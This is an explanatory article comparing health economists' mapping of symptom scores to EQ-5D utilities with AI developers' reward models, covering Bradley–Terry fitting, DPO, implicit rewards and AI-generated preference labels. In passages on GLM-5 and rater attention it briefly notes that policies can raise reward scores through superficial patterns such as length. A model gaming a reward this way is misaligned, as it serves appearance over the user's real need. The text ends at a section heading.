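# Learned proxies for human preferences that were never collected

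## Predicting a preference that nobody recorded

A learned proxy for human preferences is a statistical model that predicts what people would prefer in cases where nobody collected their answers. Analysts fit the model to cases where people did answer, then use its predictions in place of the missing answers. Two fields routinely do this, though they describe it in different terms. Health economists predict how highly people would value a patient's state of health when a clinical trial recorded only symptoms. AI developers predict which of a chatbot's answers people would like better, and often train the chatbot on those predictions.

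### A trial with pain scores and no utilities

Glucosamine is a treatment for osteoarthritis, sold as a supplement and in some countries as a prescription drug. Researchers often test it with WOMAC (the Western Ontario and McMaster Universities Osteoarthritis Index), a questionnaire with five questions on pain, two on stiffness and seventeen on physical function. Patients rate each from 0 (no problem) to 4 (extreme).

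Suppose patients on the drug end the trial with four points less pain than patients on placebo. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug can't do much with that number, because it has no common scale for comparing four points of knee pain with, say, a month of remission from cancer. Even within WOMAC, the total just adds up the answers, so a point of stiffness counts as much as a point of pain, regardless of which matters more to patients.

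The health service needs a utility, which in health economics is a preference score for a state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. States that people consider worse than death get negative scores. A common way to obtain utilities is the EQ-5D, a form with five questions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the three-level version (3L), the patient reports no, some or severe problems on each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. A table called the value set then assigns a utility to every state. The British value set is based on a survey of 3,395 UK residents and ranges from 1 to −0.594 (Barton, Sach and colleagues, 2008, *Do estimates of cost-utility based on the EQ-5D differ*). A newer version (5L) has five levels per question and therefore 3,125 states.

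Each utility therefore depends on two groups of people. The patient describes the health state, and members of the public have judged how good or bad such a state is. When a trial leaves out the EQ-5D, the public's judgments still exist, but the patient's description is missing.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by its utility, so a drug that raises a patient's utility from 0.60 to 0.68 for half a year adds 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 QALYs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it adds. Barton and colleagues could calculate an ICER for a trial of advice for people with knee pain because the participants had filled in the EQ-5D. Over two years, diet and exercise advice together cost about £784 more per person than a leaflet and added 0.060 more QALYs, or roughly £13,000 per QALY.

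Bruyère, Reginster and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-effectiveness evaluation of glucosamine for osteoarthritis*, wanted to evaluate ten glucosamine trials but had no recorded preferences from the patients. They used an equation that other researchers had fitted on other patients, which predicts utility from the three WOMAC subscores, age, sex and years since diagnosis. They applied it to simulated patients because they had only summary statistics for most of the trials. At six months, crystalline glucosamine sulfate cost €4,807 per QALY compared with placebo, while the other formulations did worse than placebo.

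To check the method, the researchers compared their simulated utilities with published ones from the only trial that had any. Both sets showed a gain of 0.08 on the drug and 0.05 on placebo. However, according to *Role of glucosamine in the treatment for osteoarthritis*, the economists who published the trial's utilities had also converted them from clinical scores. The agreement is therefore evidence that the simulation can reproduce a conversion, but not that patients would have reported those utilities.

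### A chatbot whose answers almost nobody rates

People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then. That number has since grown to 1.2 billion, an OpenAI product lead told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*.

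Users rate very few of the answers they get. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in their sample produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant.

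Developers fill this gap with a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They train it on human comparisons, or on substitutes for them, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The AI system that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use the scores to select training data, to train the policy to write higher-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several answers the policy has written.

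Hong and colleagues use a reward model in place of users. They took 4,900 queries where the original answer had drawn negative feedback, had 26 language models write new answers, and used the reward model to label each one good or bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 57.1% of its answers labeled good. That figure is based on predictions, because the users who had disliked the original answers never saw the new ones.

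### The shared structure

Both examples involve a *decision* that depends on a human judgement, the *target preference*. Nobody recorded this preference for the cases at hand, which are called the *new cases*. A second dataset, the *linking data*, contains the target preference along with information that is also available for the new cases. The analyst uses the linking data to learn a *proxy*, a prediction that stands in for the target preference, and bases the decision on it.

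| | Joint-pain trial | Chatbot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Target preference | Utility of each patient's health during the trial | Whether the user would have liked the new answer |
| Linking data | Other patients who reported both WOMAC scores and utilities | Logged answers with users' reactions |
| Proxy | Equation from WOMAC scores to utility | Reward model |
| New cases | Patients in the glucosamine trials | New answers to the 4,900 queries |
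| Decision | Whether to pay for the drug | Which chatbot serves users better |

Linking data for WOMAC and the EQ-5D do exist. Wailoo, Hernandez Alava and Escobar Martinez (2014), in *Modelling the relationship between the WOMAC osteoarthritis index and EQ-5D*, used a registry of 1,768 patients from 15 Spanish hospitals who were about to have a knee or hip replaced. The patients received both questionnaires by post before surgery and again 3, 6 and 12 months after it. Health economists call the whole procedure "mapping". (Sensory scientists use "preference mapping" for a different technique, which charts how consumers' liking of products relates to taste, smell and texture.)

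In symbols, let *Y* be the target preference and *X* the information available in both places, such as WOMAC scores and age, or the text of a prompt and its answer. The linking data contain pairs (*X*, *Y*) and the new cases contain only *X*. When *Y* is a number such as a utility, the analyst uses the linking data to estimate

f(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the average target preference among cases that look like *x*, and then puts f(*X*) where *Y* should have been. Reward models usually learn from choices between two answers, so what they predict is the probability that a person picks one over the other, but the division of the data is the same.

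The same structure appears outside these two fields. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, study companies that test two versions of a product on a language model in place of users. One sample contains both human and language model responses, while the other contains only the model's. They prove that the second sample can still yield the effect on humans if two conditions, surrogacy and comparability, hold. A later section discusses these conditions.

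Persson and colleagues also point out that analysts can partly check the conditions on past data, but in general nobody can verify the predicted effect of a new intervention without asking humans. This limit applies just as much to mapping and reward models. Unlike a randomised experiment on people, which gets its validity from its design, an experiment on predictions relies on assumptions, and they think those assumptions are hardest to defend where skipping the humans would save the most.

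### Why the preference is missing

When a preference is missing in health economics, it is usually because nobody asked for it, though they could have. Researchers often fill the gap by mapping, which estimates utilities from other outcome measures. The task force report *Use of Mapping to Estimate Utility Values from Non-Preference-Based Outcome Measures* (Wailoo, Hernandez Alava and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 79 appraisals by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. Almost a quarter of them relied on mapping. Longworth and Rowen, in *Mapping to Obtain EQ-5D Utility Values*, call it a "second-best" solution and advise investigators to collect utilities directly in most cases. Even if new trials do so, mapping won't end soon, because health services compare new treatments with older ones, and the evidence on those comes from old trials.

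A later survey can only partly fill this gap. If the trial ended years ago, a form sent to its patients today would record how their knees are now, not how they were during the trial. Investigators can add the EQ-5D to the next trial, or give it to similar patients at the same stage of treatment, but they can't recover the answers the original patients would have given. Missing preferences are easier to collect for chatbot logs, because the prompt and the answer are still on file and a developer can show them to a paid rater. The rater's preference may still differ from that of the user who needed the answer.

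In other cases, the thing to be judged did not exist when people gave their judgements. The clearest example is a policy in training. Every update changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score answers that nobody could have compared when the linking data was collected. A survey only partly solves this. People can rate the new answers once they exist, and Zhong and colleagues note that some developers collect fresh comparisons during training for this reason, but the next update produces different answers that those ratings don't cover.

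Health economists face a milder version of this problem. A trial may follow patients for six months, while the economic model built on it covers the rest of their lives, including years and stages of disease that those patients haven't reached. But the economists can survey other people who already have, say, severe arthritis, whereas AI developers can't yet have anyone rate the output of next month's policy.

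Preferences are hardest to predict when people cannot judge reliably even with the object in front of them. Preference training relies on judging being easier than producing. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on learning from human feedback that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But Zhong and colleagues observe that when a system outperforms humans at a task, humans struggle to evaluate its more complex behaviour. The problem starts well before superhuman performance, since a developer may be satisfied with code that is plausible but subtly wrong, as Nam and colleagues remark.

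Another survey doesn't help here because it would measure whether something looks right to respondents, and the decision depends on whether it is right. Some health questionnaires have a related problem. The Spanish registry excluded patients with cancer or severe organic or psychiatric disease because their condition might have kept them from completing the forms, so the utilities of some of the sickest people are missing from the linking data too.

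### Noisy labels and ordinary missing answers

A missing target preference differs from a noisy label, where people did judge the case but the recorded judgements contain errors. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT in which the user has to choose between two nearly identical answers, so a click on one may mean very little. Collecting more judgements of the same pair helps with noise because random errors tend to cancel out, but a case with no judgements has nothing to average. Noise still matters indirectly, because a proxy fitted on noisy linking data inherits any systematic error in that data.

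Predicting a preference that nobody recorded also differs from filling in ordinary missing answers. Of the 389 people in the knee-pain trial that Barton and colleagues analysed, 259 completed both questionnaires on all four occasions. The other 130 left gaps, but an analyst can estimate their missing answers from participants who received the same advice and filled in the same forms over the same period. The main worry is whether people who skip forms differ from people who don't. When a trial never included the EQ-5D, everything the analyst knows about the link between symptoms and utility comes from outside the trial.

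Only a few chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down, so predicting how the rest would have rated their answers is in principle a missing-data problem with a response rate below 1%. However, the users who respond are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that they select themselves and may respond mostly when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad. A model trained on their ratings would then have to predict reactions to unremarkable answers, which make up most of the traffic. When the developer releases a new chatbot, all the existing ratings are for answers from an older one.

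## How reward models predict which answer people prefer

Because few users rate answers, developers pay people to compare them. For each of thousands of prompts, a language model writes two answers and a rater picks the better one. The reward model learns from these choices and then scores answers that nobody has rated.

Raters often report more than which answer they prefer. According to Lambert, raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no ties allowed. But almost all developers train only on which answer the rater chose. Developers can also create some pairs without a rater. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without mentioning lowercase, and record the first answer as the chosen one, because a few lines of code can check whether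 it followed the instruction.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, as *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) recounts. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The model assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

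P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Suppose a user wants help with a cover letter, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.3 and answer B a score of 1.3. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(-1)), or 73%. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, so it can also be estimated from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1.

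Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected).

If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 when the rater chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 when the rater chooses B. Each training step shifts the gap between the two scores towards the rater's choice, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer. That probability is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B, so surprising choices change the scores most. This is logistic regression on score differences, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it.

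The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own score, like a chess player's rating, so it cannot make predictions about an item that nobody has compared. A reward model can score new answers because it uses the same neural network to compute every score from the text of the prompt and the answer. How good those scores are depends on whether the network learned from the comparisons the qualities that raters cared about, or only features that tended to accompany them, such as length.

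### What comparisons leave undetermined

If the reward model gave the two cover-letter answers 7.3 and 6.3 instead of 2.3 and 1.3, the gap would still be 1, so every prediction and loss based on it would stay the same. A developer could add 5 to all scores for this prompt and subtract 40 from all scores for the next one without making the fit better or worse.

Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices can't show whether a cover letter that scores 2.3 is better than a bug fix that scores 1.9. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which answers are predicted to win, so analysts ranking a fixed set of items choose the constant by a rule, such as making all scores add up to zero. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other, a condition that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) includes in its definition of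 when the scores have a unique solution. Ordinary chatbot data has no such chain between prompts. The network still puts both answers on one scale, but the offset between the two prompts is a by-product of its starting weights and how it generalises. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the same conclusion about whole domains. If no training pair crosses from one domain to another, the data provides no basis for comparing scores between them.

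Reward scores have no fixed points, unlike health utilities, where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. To compare scores across prompts, a developer has to add an assumption, for instance that the average answer is equally good for every prompt, or collect another kind of data, such as ratings of single answers as acceptable or not.

The missing constant often does no harm. It can't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a common training method in which the constant also cancels out. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation. The constant does matter when a developer uses a single cut-off for all prompts, such as keeping every answer that scores above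 2 as training data. The cut-off would then keep mediocre answers to prompts with a high constant and discard good answers to prompts with a low one.

Even the gap between two answers to one prompt has more than one explanation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who don't fully examine what they are comparing:

log-odds of choosing A = attention × (true value of A − true value of B) + default.

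The default is whatever inclines raters towards an answer before they have weighed it up. Suppose again that 73% choose A, so the log-odds are 1. A may be better by 1, if raters give the question their full attention and have no default. A may be better by 4, if they give it a quarter of their full attention and have no default. Or B may be better by 1, if they give it their full attention but have a default of 2 in favour of A, perhaps because A is longer and looks more thorough. The paper proves that for any set of true values there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. More comparisons of the same sort, or a larger reward model, therefore can't show which explanation is right. A different kind of evidence might, such as choices by raters who had time to check both answers.

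### Raters who disagree

A 73% chance of picking answer A can come from raters who are all slightly unsure or from two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose three-quarters of the raters like short answers and pick A, the shorter one, 90% of the time, while the rest want detail and pick A only 22% of the time. Together they pick A 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.22 = 73% of the time, so the reward model learns a score gap of 1. The right gap would be 2.2 for the first group and −1.3 for the second. The model therefore understates how much the majority likes A and reverses the minority's preference.

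With three answers, the pooled score can fail to reflect any rater's ranking. Suppose a third of the raters rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each pair, even though every rater has a definite order.

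Lambert connects the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, under which no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness criteria. Fitting one score to everybody's choices amounts to a voting rule, so better training can't get around the theorem. A developer could fit a separate score for each group of raters, but would first have to identify the groups. Anonymous choices on a single pair can't identify them, because two opposed groups and one wavering group can produce the same 73%. The developer also has to decide which people to ask. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists "whose human feedback?" as the first problem with the method and notes that AI companies disclose little about how they use it.

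### Scores, verdicts and probabilities

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and uses the list to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A scalar reward model, one of several ways to get a score from a language model, keeps the network but replaces this last step. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an explicit reward model. It produces scores quickly but without reasons for them.

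A generative judge writes an assessment in words and ends with a verdict, such as which of two answers is better. Developers can train it by checking the verdict against the rater's choice. But a judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so this training can reward a worthless argument. Human critiques can also be used to check the reasoning, but they are scarcer than choices. Of the 60,000 pairs in the training data for *EnGRICH* (2026), only 12,000 include one.

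Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each answer, but a judge that compares two answers only picks the better one. *RRC* (2026) gets a number by having the judge compare each new answer with a few fixed anchor answers to the same prompt and counting the wins. With four anchors, an answer that beats three of them scores 3. The anchors come from a reference model that doesn't change during training, so the standard stays the same as the policy improves. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar comparison with a fixed reference answer. The model's developers also penalise excessive length and give no reward to answers with fabricated citations, which suggests that they didn't trust the judge alone to catch these faults.

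In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a rubric (a list of criteria) for each prompt, and another uses it to score each answer separately instead of judging answers in pairs. During training, both models receive a higher reward when the answer that people chose gets the higher score. The method trains on the same comparisons as a scalar reward model, but a developer can read the criteria.

*GLM-5* combines fixed rules, generative judges and what it calls outcome reward models. According to the paper, outcome reward models give steadier scores and train efficiently, but the policy can more easily raise its score through superficial patterns. Generative judges resist this better, but their scores vary more.

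Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Ordinary training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as, the reference. The policy that strikes the best balance gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

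r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the score gap, and comparisons don't need to determine it. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the raters' choices. The trained policy also serves as an *implicit* reward model that scores an answer highly if training made it much more probable.

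With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by e^10, or about 22,000. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over 200 tokens this factor comes to only about 5% per token.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. But in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues found that implicit models did worse on unfamiliar data. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on chat, instruction-following and summarisation data. On test pairs from the same source as the training pairs, the two types performed about equally well. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model did better more than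 90% of the time. Across five such settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues trained a small model for two more rounds on new answers labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward model. With explicit labels, its answers beat GPT-4's in 13.9% of comparisons on a standard test, against 11.1% with implicit labels.

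One explanation was that the implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Recognising such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), but it couldn't produce a single valid route. It had therefore learned to recognise solutions without learning to write them.

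Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. When an explicit model trains on a pair of answers, the score of a third answer rises if its hidden representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. These representations largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer rises too. An implicit score is built from the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one token more probable leaves less probability for the others. If the chosen answer begins with "Yes", training makes "Yes" more probable there, which can make "Sure" less probable, although the two mean the same.

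To demonstrate the effect, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore led them to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

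The gap was smaller with realistic data, and the explicit model wasn't always more accurate. The researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or maths. The table shows the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
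| Chat | Same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Maths, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Sensitivity to wording explains the second and fifth rows well. It doesn't explain why implicit models trained on chat did ten points better on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. The 2024 study found implicit rewards worse even when the prompts changed, but its models went from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles, a much smaller step than from chat to maths, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Developers scoring new phrasings of familiar tasks have good reason to prefer an explicit model, but the evidence is mixed for unfamiliar tasks.

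In a generative variant, a language model is prompted to judge whether an answer is good, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. This variant behaved like the explicit models. Its score is the probability of the verdict rather than of the answer's wording, so competition between synonyms doesn't affect it.

Both studies relied heavily on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers instead of people. Many of these accuracies therefore measure how well a model predicts GPT-4's judgments.

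### When a model supplies the labels

Developers have used such labels deliberately since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. *Claude's Constitution* describes two phases of training. In the first, the model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of written principles. In the second, a model uses the principles to choose the most harmless of several outputs, and its choices replace human feedback in reinforcement learning.

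In an ordinary reward model, the data linking the model to human preferences are people's own choices between pairs of answers. With AI feedback, another model labels the training pairs by predicting which answer people would judge less harmful, and nobody records a human judgement of harmlessness for any of them. People contribute the principles that the judging model applies and the writing it learned from. The developer assumes that the model applies those principles as people would.

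*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) prints the instructions for producing such a label. The judging model receives the full text of Claude's current constitution, a prompt and several numbered answers. It must explain in two or three sentences which answer is best according to the constitution's principles, then give that answer's number on a separate line. The number is used in place of a human rater's choice.

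Large developers now mix labels from models and people. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic also hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Google also uses both. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a commentary on Google's 2025 technical report, quotes the report's term "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", where the critic is a language model instructed to grade responses. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the training material.

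None of these documents gives the proportions of human choices and model labels, so an outsider can't tell whether training relies mainly on human choices or uses them only for small corrections to the model's labels. The legal scholar Yuval Shany makes the related complaint in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution contains little information about how Anthropic incorporates it into training.

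A judge trained on human choices can label many more answer pairs than people did. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) first trains a judge on existing preference data. The policy then writes two new answers to each prompt, and the judge picks one. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers show it each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer both times. DPO then trains the policy on these choices. The check removes inconsistent labels, but it doesn't catch a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer.

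Human input can also take forms other than choices between answers. *GLM-5* found that a policy that learns only from model-written answers drifts towards verbose, formulaic prose, so its training includes answers by human experts. Experts can also write rubrics, though *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that much of the work on rubrics assumes a model can derive almost equally informative ones from a reference answer.

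*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) measured how much training on human choices helps predict which of two long research reports people prefer. General rubrics written by people for all reports did barely better than chance. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write a separate rubric for each question. When the training reward was based on another language model's judgement of rubric quality, the rubrics predicted 61.0% of the human choices. When it was based on agreement with human choices, they predicted 64.6%, and combining the two rewards raised this to 65.2%.

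## How health economists map symptoms to preference scores

Health economists have a utility for every patient in their linking data, so unlike the developers of most reward models, they have a number to learn from. Regression is the usual way to predict a number, but utilities differ from most numbers people use it to predict.

### How often trials leave a gap

A trial can include the EQ-5D and still not supply the utilities an economist needs. In *Mapping to Estimate Health State Utilities*, a NICE-funded guide, Wailoo, Hernandez Alava and Pudney (2023) point out that many cancer trials stop measuring quality of life once the tumour progresses, even though the economic model needs a utility for the months or years after that. A trial also provides little data on side effects so rare that hardly any participants had them.

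A 2013 review found mapping in almost a quarter of 79 NICE appraisals, including conversions from a psoriasis severity index, a cancer questionnaire and two constipation questionnaires. *Evidence of Mapping Malpractice?* covers appraisals from March 2020 to February 2025. Of the 365 left after excluding those that NICE had terminated or superseded, or that had no cost-utility analysis, 184 (half) used mapping. But 126 of those converted answers to the five-level EQ-5D into three-level utilities, which is much easier than starting from symptoms. Only 64, or 18% of the 365, used any other kind of mapping, slightly below the share in the 2013 review.

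### Direct mapping

Suppose a health questionnaire had just one question, about pain, and the public valued its three possible answers at 1, 0.8 and 0.3. The linking data cover 200 patients who answered this question and also filled in a symptom form that scores pain from 0 to 20. Half scored 4 on the form and half scored 12.

| Answer | Value | Patients with pain score 4 | Patients with pain score 12 |
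|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Some pain | 0.8 | 60 | 55 |
| Severe pain | 0.3 | 10 | 40 |
| Average utility | | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Direct mapping replaces each patient's answer with its value and then regresses those values on the symptom score. Here the best straight line passes through both averages:

utility = 0.91 − 0.025 × pain score.

Researchers can apply this equation to a trial that used only the symptom form. If patients average 10 on placebo and 6 on the drug, their predicted utilities are 0.66 and 0.76, a predicted gain of 0.10 from the drug.

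The line looks doubtful at both ends. It gives a patient with a pain score of 0 a utility of 0.91, although that patient would probably answer "no pain" and get a utility of 1. At a score of 20 it gives 0.41, which is too high if nearly everyone with that score has severe pain.

In their 2017 task force report, Wailoo and colleagues accept using the average utility in each category instead of an equation if the economic model needs utilities for only a few categories of a single measure and the linking data have plenty of patients in each. Regression becomes necessary when age or a second symptom measure also matters, or when the model needs utilities for patients outside the range of the data.

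### Response mapping

Response mapping predicts the patient's answer first and brings in the public's values afterwards. In the example, the first step estimates that a patient with a pain score of 4 has a 30% chance of answering "no pain", 60% of "some pain" and 10% of "severe pain". The second step averages the values over those chances:

0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.81.

At a pain score of 12, the same calculation gives 0.61. The two methods agree at these scores because the example is simple, but they differ at others. Response mapping can never predict a utility above 1 or below 0.3 because it only averages existing utility values.

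The most likely answer is "some pain" at both scores, so assuming that each patient gives the most likely answer would assign everyone 0.8. An eight-point difference in pain would then appear to have no effect on the preference score. Dakin, Gray and Murray (2012), in *Mapping analyses to estimate EQ-5D utilities and responses*, avoided this shortcut because earlier work had shown that it underestimates how many patients have severe problems.

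Now suppose a new survey finds that the public values severe pain at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The chances of each answer don't depend on what the public thinks of them, so the analyst keeps the first step and redoes the arithmetic:

- at a pain score of 4, 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.83;
- at a pain score of 12, 0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.69.

The difference between the groups shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. With direct mapping, the coefficients already incorporate the old values, so the analyst would have to rescore every patient in the linking data and refit the line. Someone who has only the published equation can't do this.

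A model that predicts which of three answers a person will give can be used with new values for those answers, but it can't predict answers to a five-level version of the question. The task force also warns that a model that fits well under one value set may not fit well under another. An error in the predicted share of severe answers affects the score more when the public considers severe problems worse.

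The real EQ-5D has five questions, so the analyst fits five models and averages over all 243 health states:

E[U | x] = Σ v(s) · P(s | x).

Here v(s) is the value of state *s*, and P(s | x) is the chance that a patient with symptoms *x* reports it. Analysts typically treat the five answers as independent given the symptoms and multiply their probabilities. Suppose 20% of patients have severe pain and 20% have severe anxiety. If the two are independent, 36% have at least one severe problem, but if the same patients have both, only 20% do. The British 3L value set makes an extra deduction from any state that includes a severe problem, so assuming independence changes the average utility. The task force therefore advises analysts to model the correlation between answers.

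Dakin and colleagues compared eight models that predict the EQ-5D from the Oxford Knee Score, a 12-question form for people having a knee replaced. They fitted the models on 134,269 questionnaires and tested them on another 45,213. Response mapping had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0356, against 0.0363 for linear regression. Its mean absolute error was 0.134, against 0.140 for linear regression, so the improvement was small compared with the error that remained.

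Response mapping also needs a sample that includes people who gave each answer. In Dakin and colleagues' data, 0.3% of questionnaires, or about 400, recorded the worst level of mobility. At that rate, a sample of 500 would include one or two, too few to learn who gives that answer.

### Why utilities are hard to model

British 3L utilities run from −0.594 to 1. A patient who reports no problems scores 1, and any problem lowers the score to 0.883 or less. Many patients score exactly 1, and the rest often form separate clusters, partly because of the extra deduction for severe problems. In Dakin and colleagues' data, 46% of the questionnaires completed before surgery contained a severe answer and so fell into the lower part of the scale.

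Linear regression accounts for none of this. It can predict utilities above 1, and it tends to underestimate utility for patients in good health and overestimate it for patients in poor health. Wailoo and colleagues call it inappropriate for mapping in their guide. The task force had been slightly less strict, making an exception for analysts who could show that the bias was absent or harmless in their own application.

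Two older remedies deal with only part of the problem. A Tobit model assumes that some patients' utility lies above 1 and that the questionnaire cuts it off, but 1 is full health by definition. A two-part model first predicts the chance of full health, then runs an ordinary regression on everyone else. This handles the spike at 1 but not the clusters lower down.

A mixture model assumes that patients belong to several hidden groups, each with its own relation between symptoms and utility. Suppose patients with a certain pain score have an average utility of 0.61. A two-group model might place 60% of them in a group that averages 0.85 and 40% in a group that averages 0.25:

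0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.61.

The right average is 0.61, even though hardly any of these patients has a utility near it. The model can also let symptoms change the chance of belonging to each group, so average utility may fall slowly while symptoms are mild and steeply once the worse-off group starts to grow. For the EQ-5D, health economists often use a version called the adjusted limited dependent variable mixture model, which also accounts for the limits of the scale. With British 3L values, it records any result above 0.883 from a group's equation as 1 and any result below −0.594 as −0.594, so a simulated patient can't have a utility of 0.95 or 1.1.

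Beta-based models use the beta distribution, which covers only the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that can make it humped, lopsided or U-shaped. Analysts rescale the utilities to that range, for instance with (utility + 0.594) / 1.594, and convert the predictions back afterwards, which keeps them within the feasible range. A single beta curve can't produce several humps or a spike at exactly 1, so analysts combine a few curves or add a separate probability of full health. *Mapping the NASH-CHECK to the EQ-5D-5L in a MASLD population* (Robinson, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the combined version doesn't reproduce the gap below 1.

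The task force found evidence in favour of both mixture and beta-based models but didn't recommend one method for all cases. Mixture models are demanding to use because the analyst must choose the number of groups and the variables that predict membership in them. In small datasets, the fitting procedure may not converge.

### What makes good linking data

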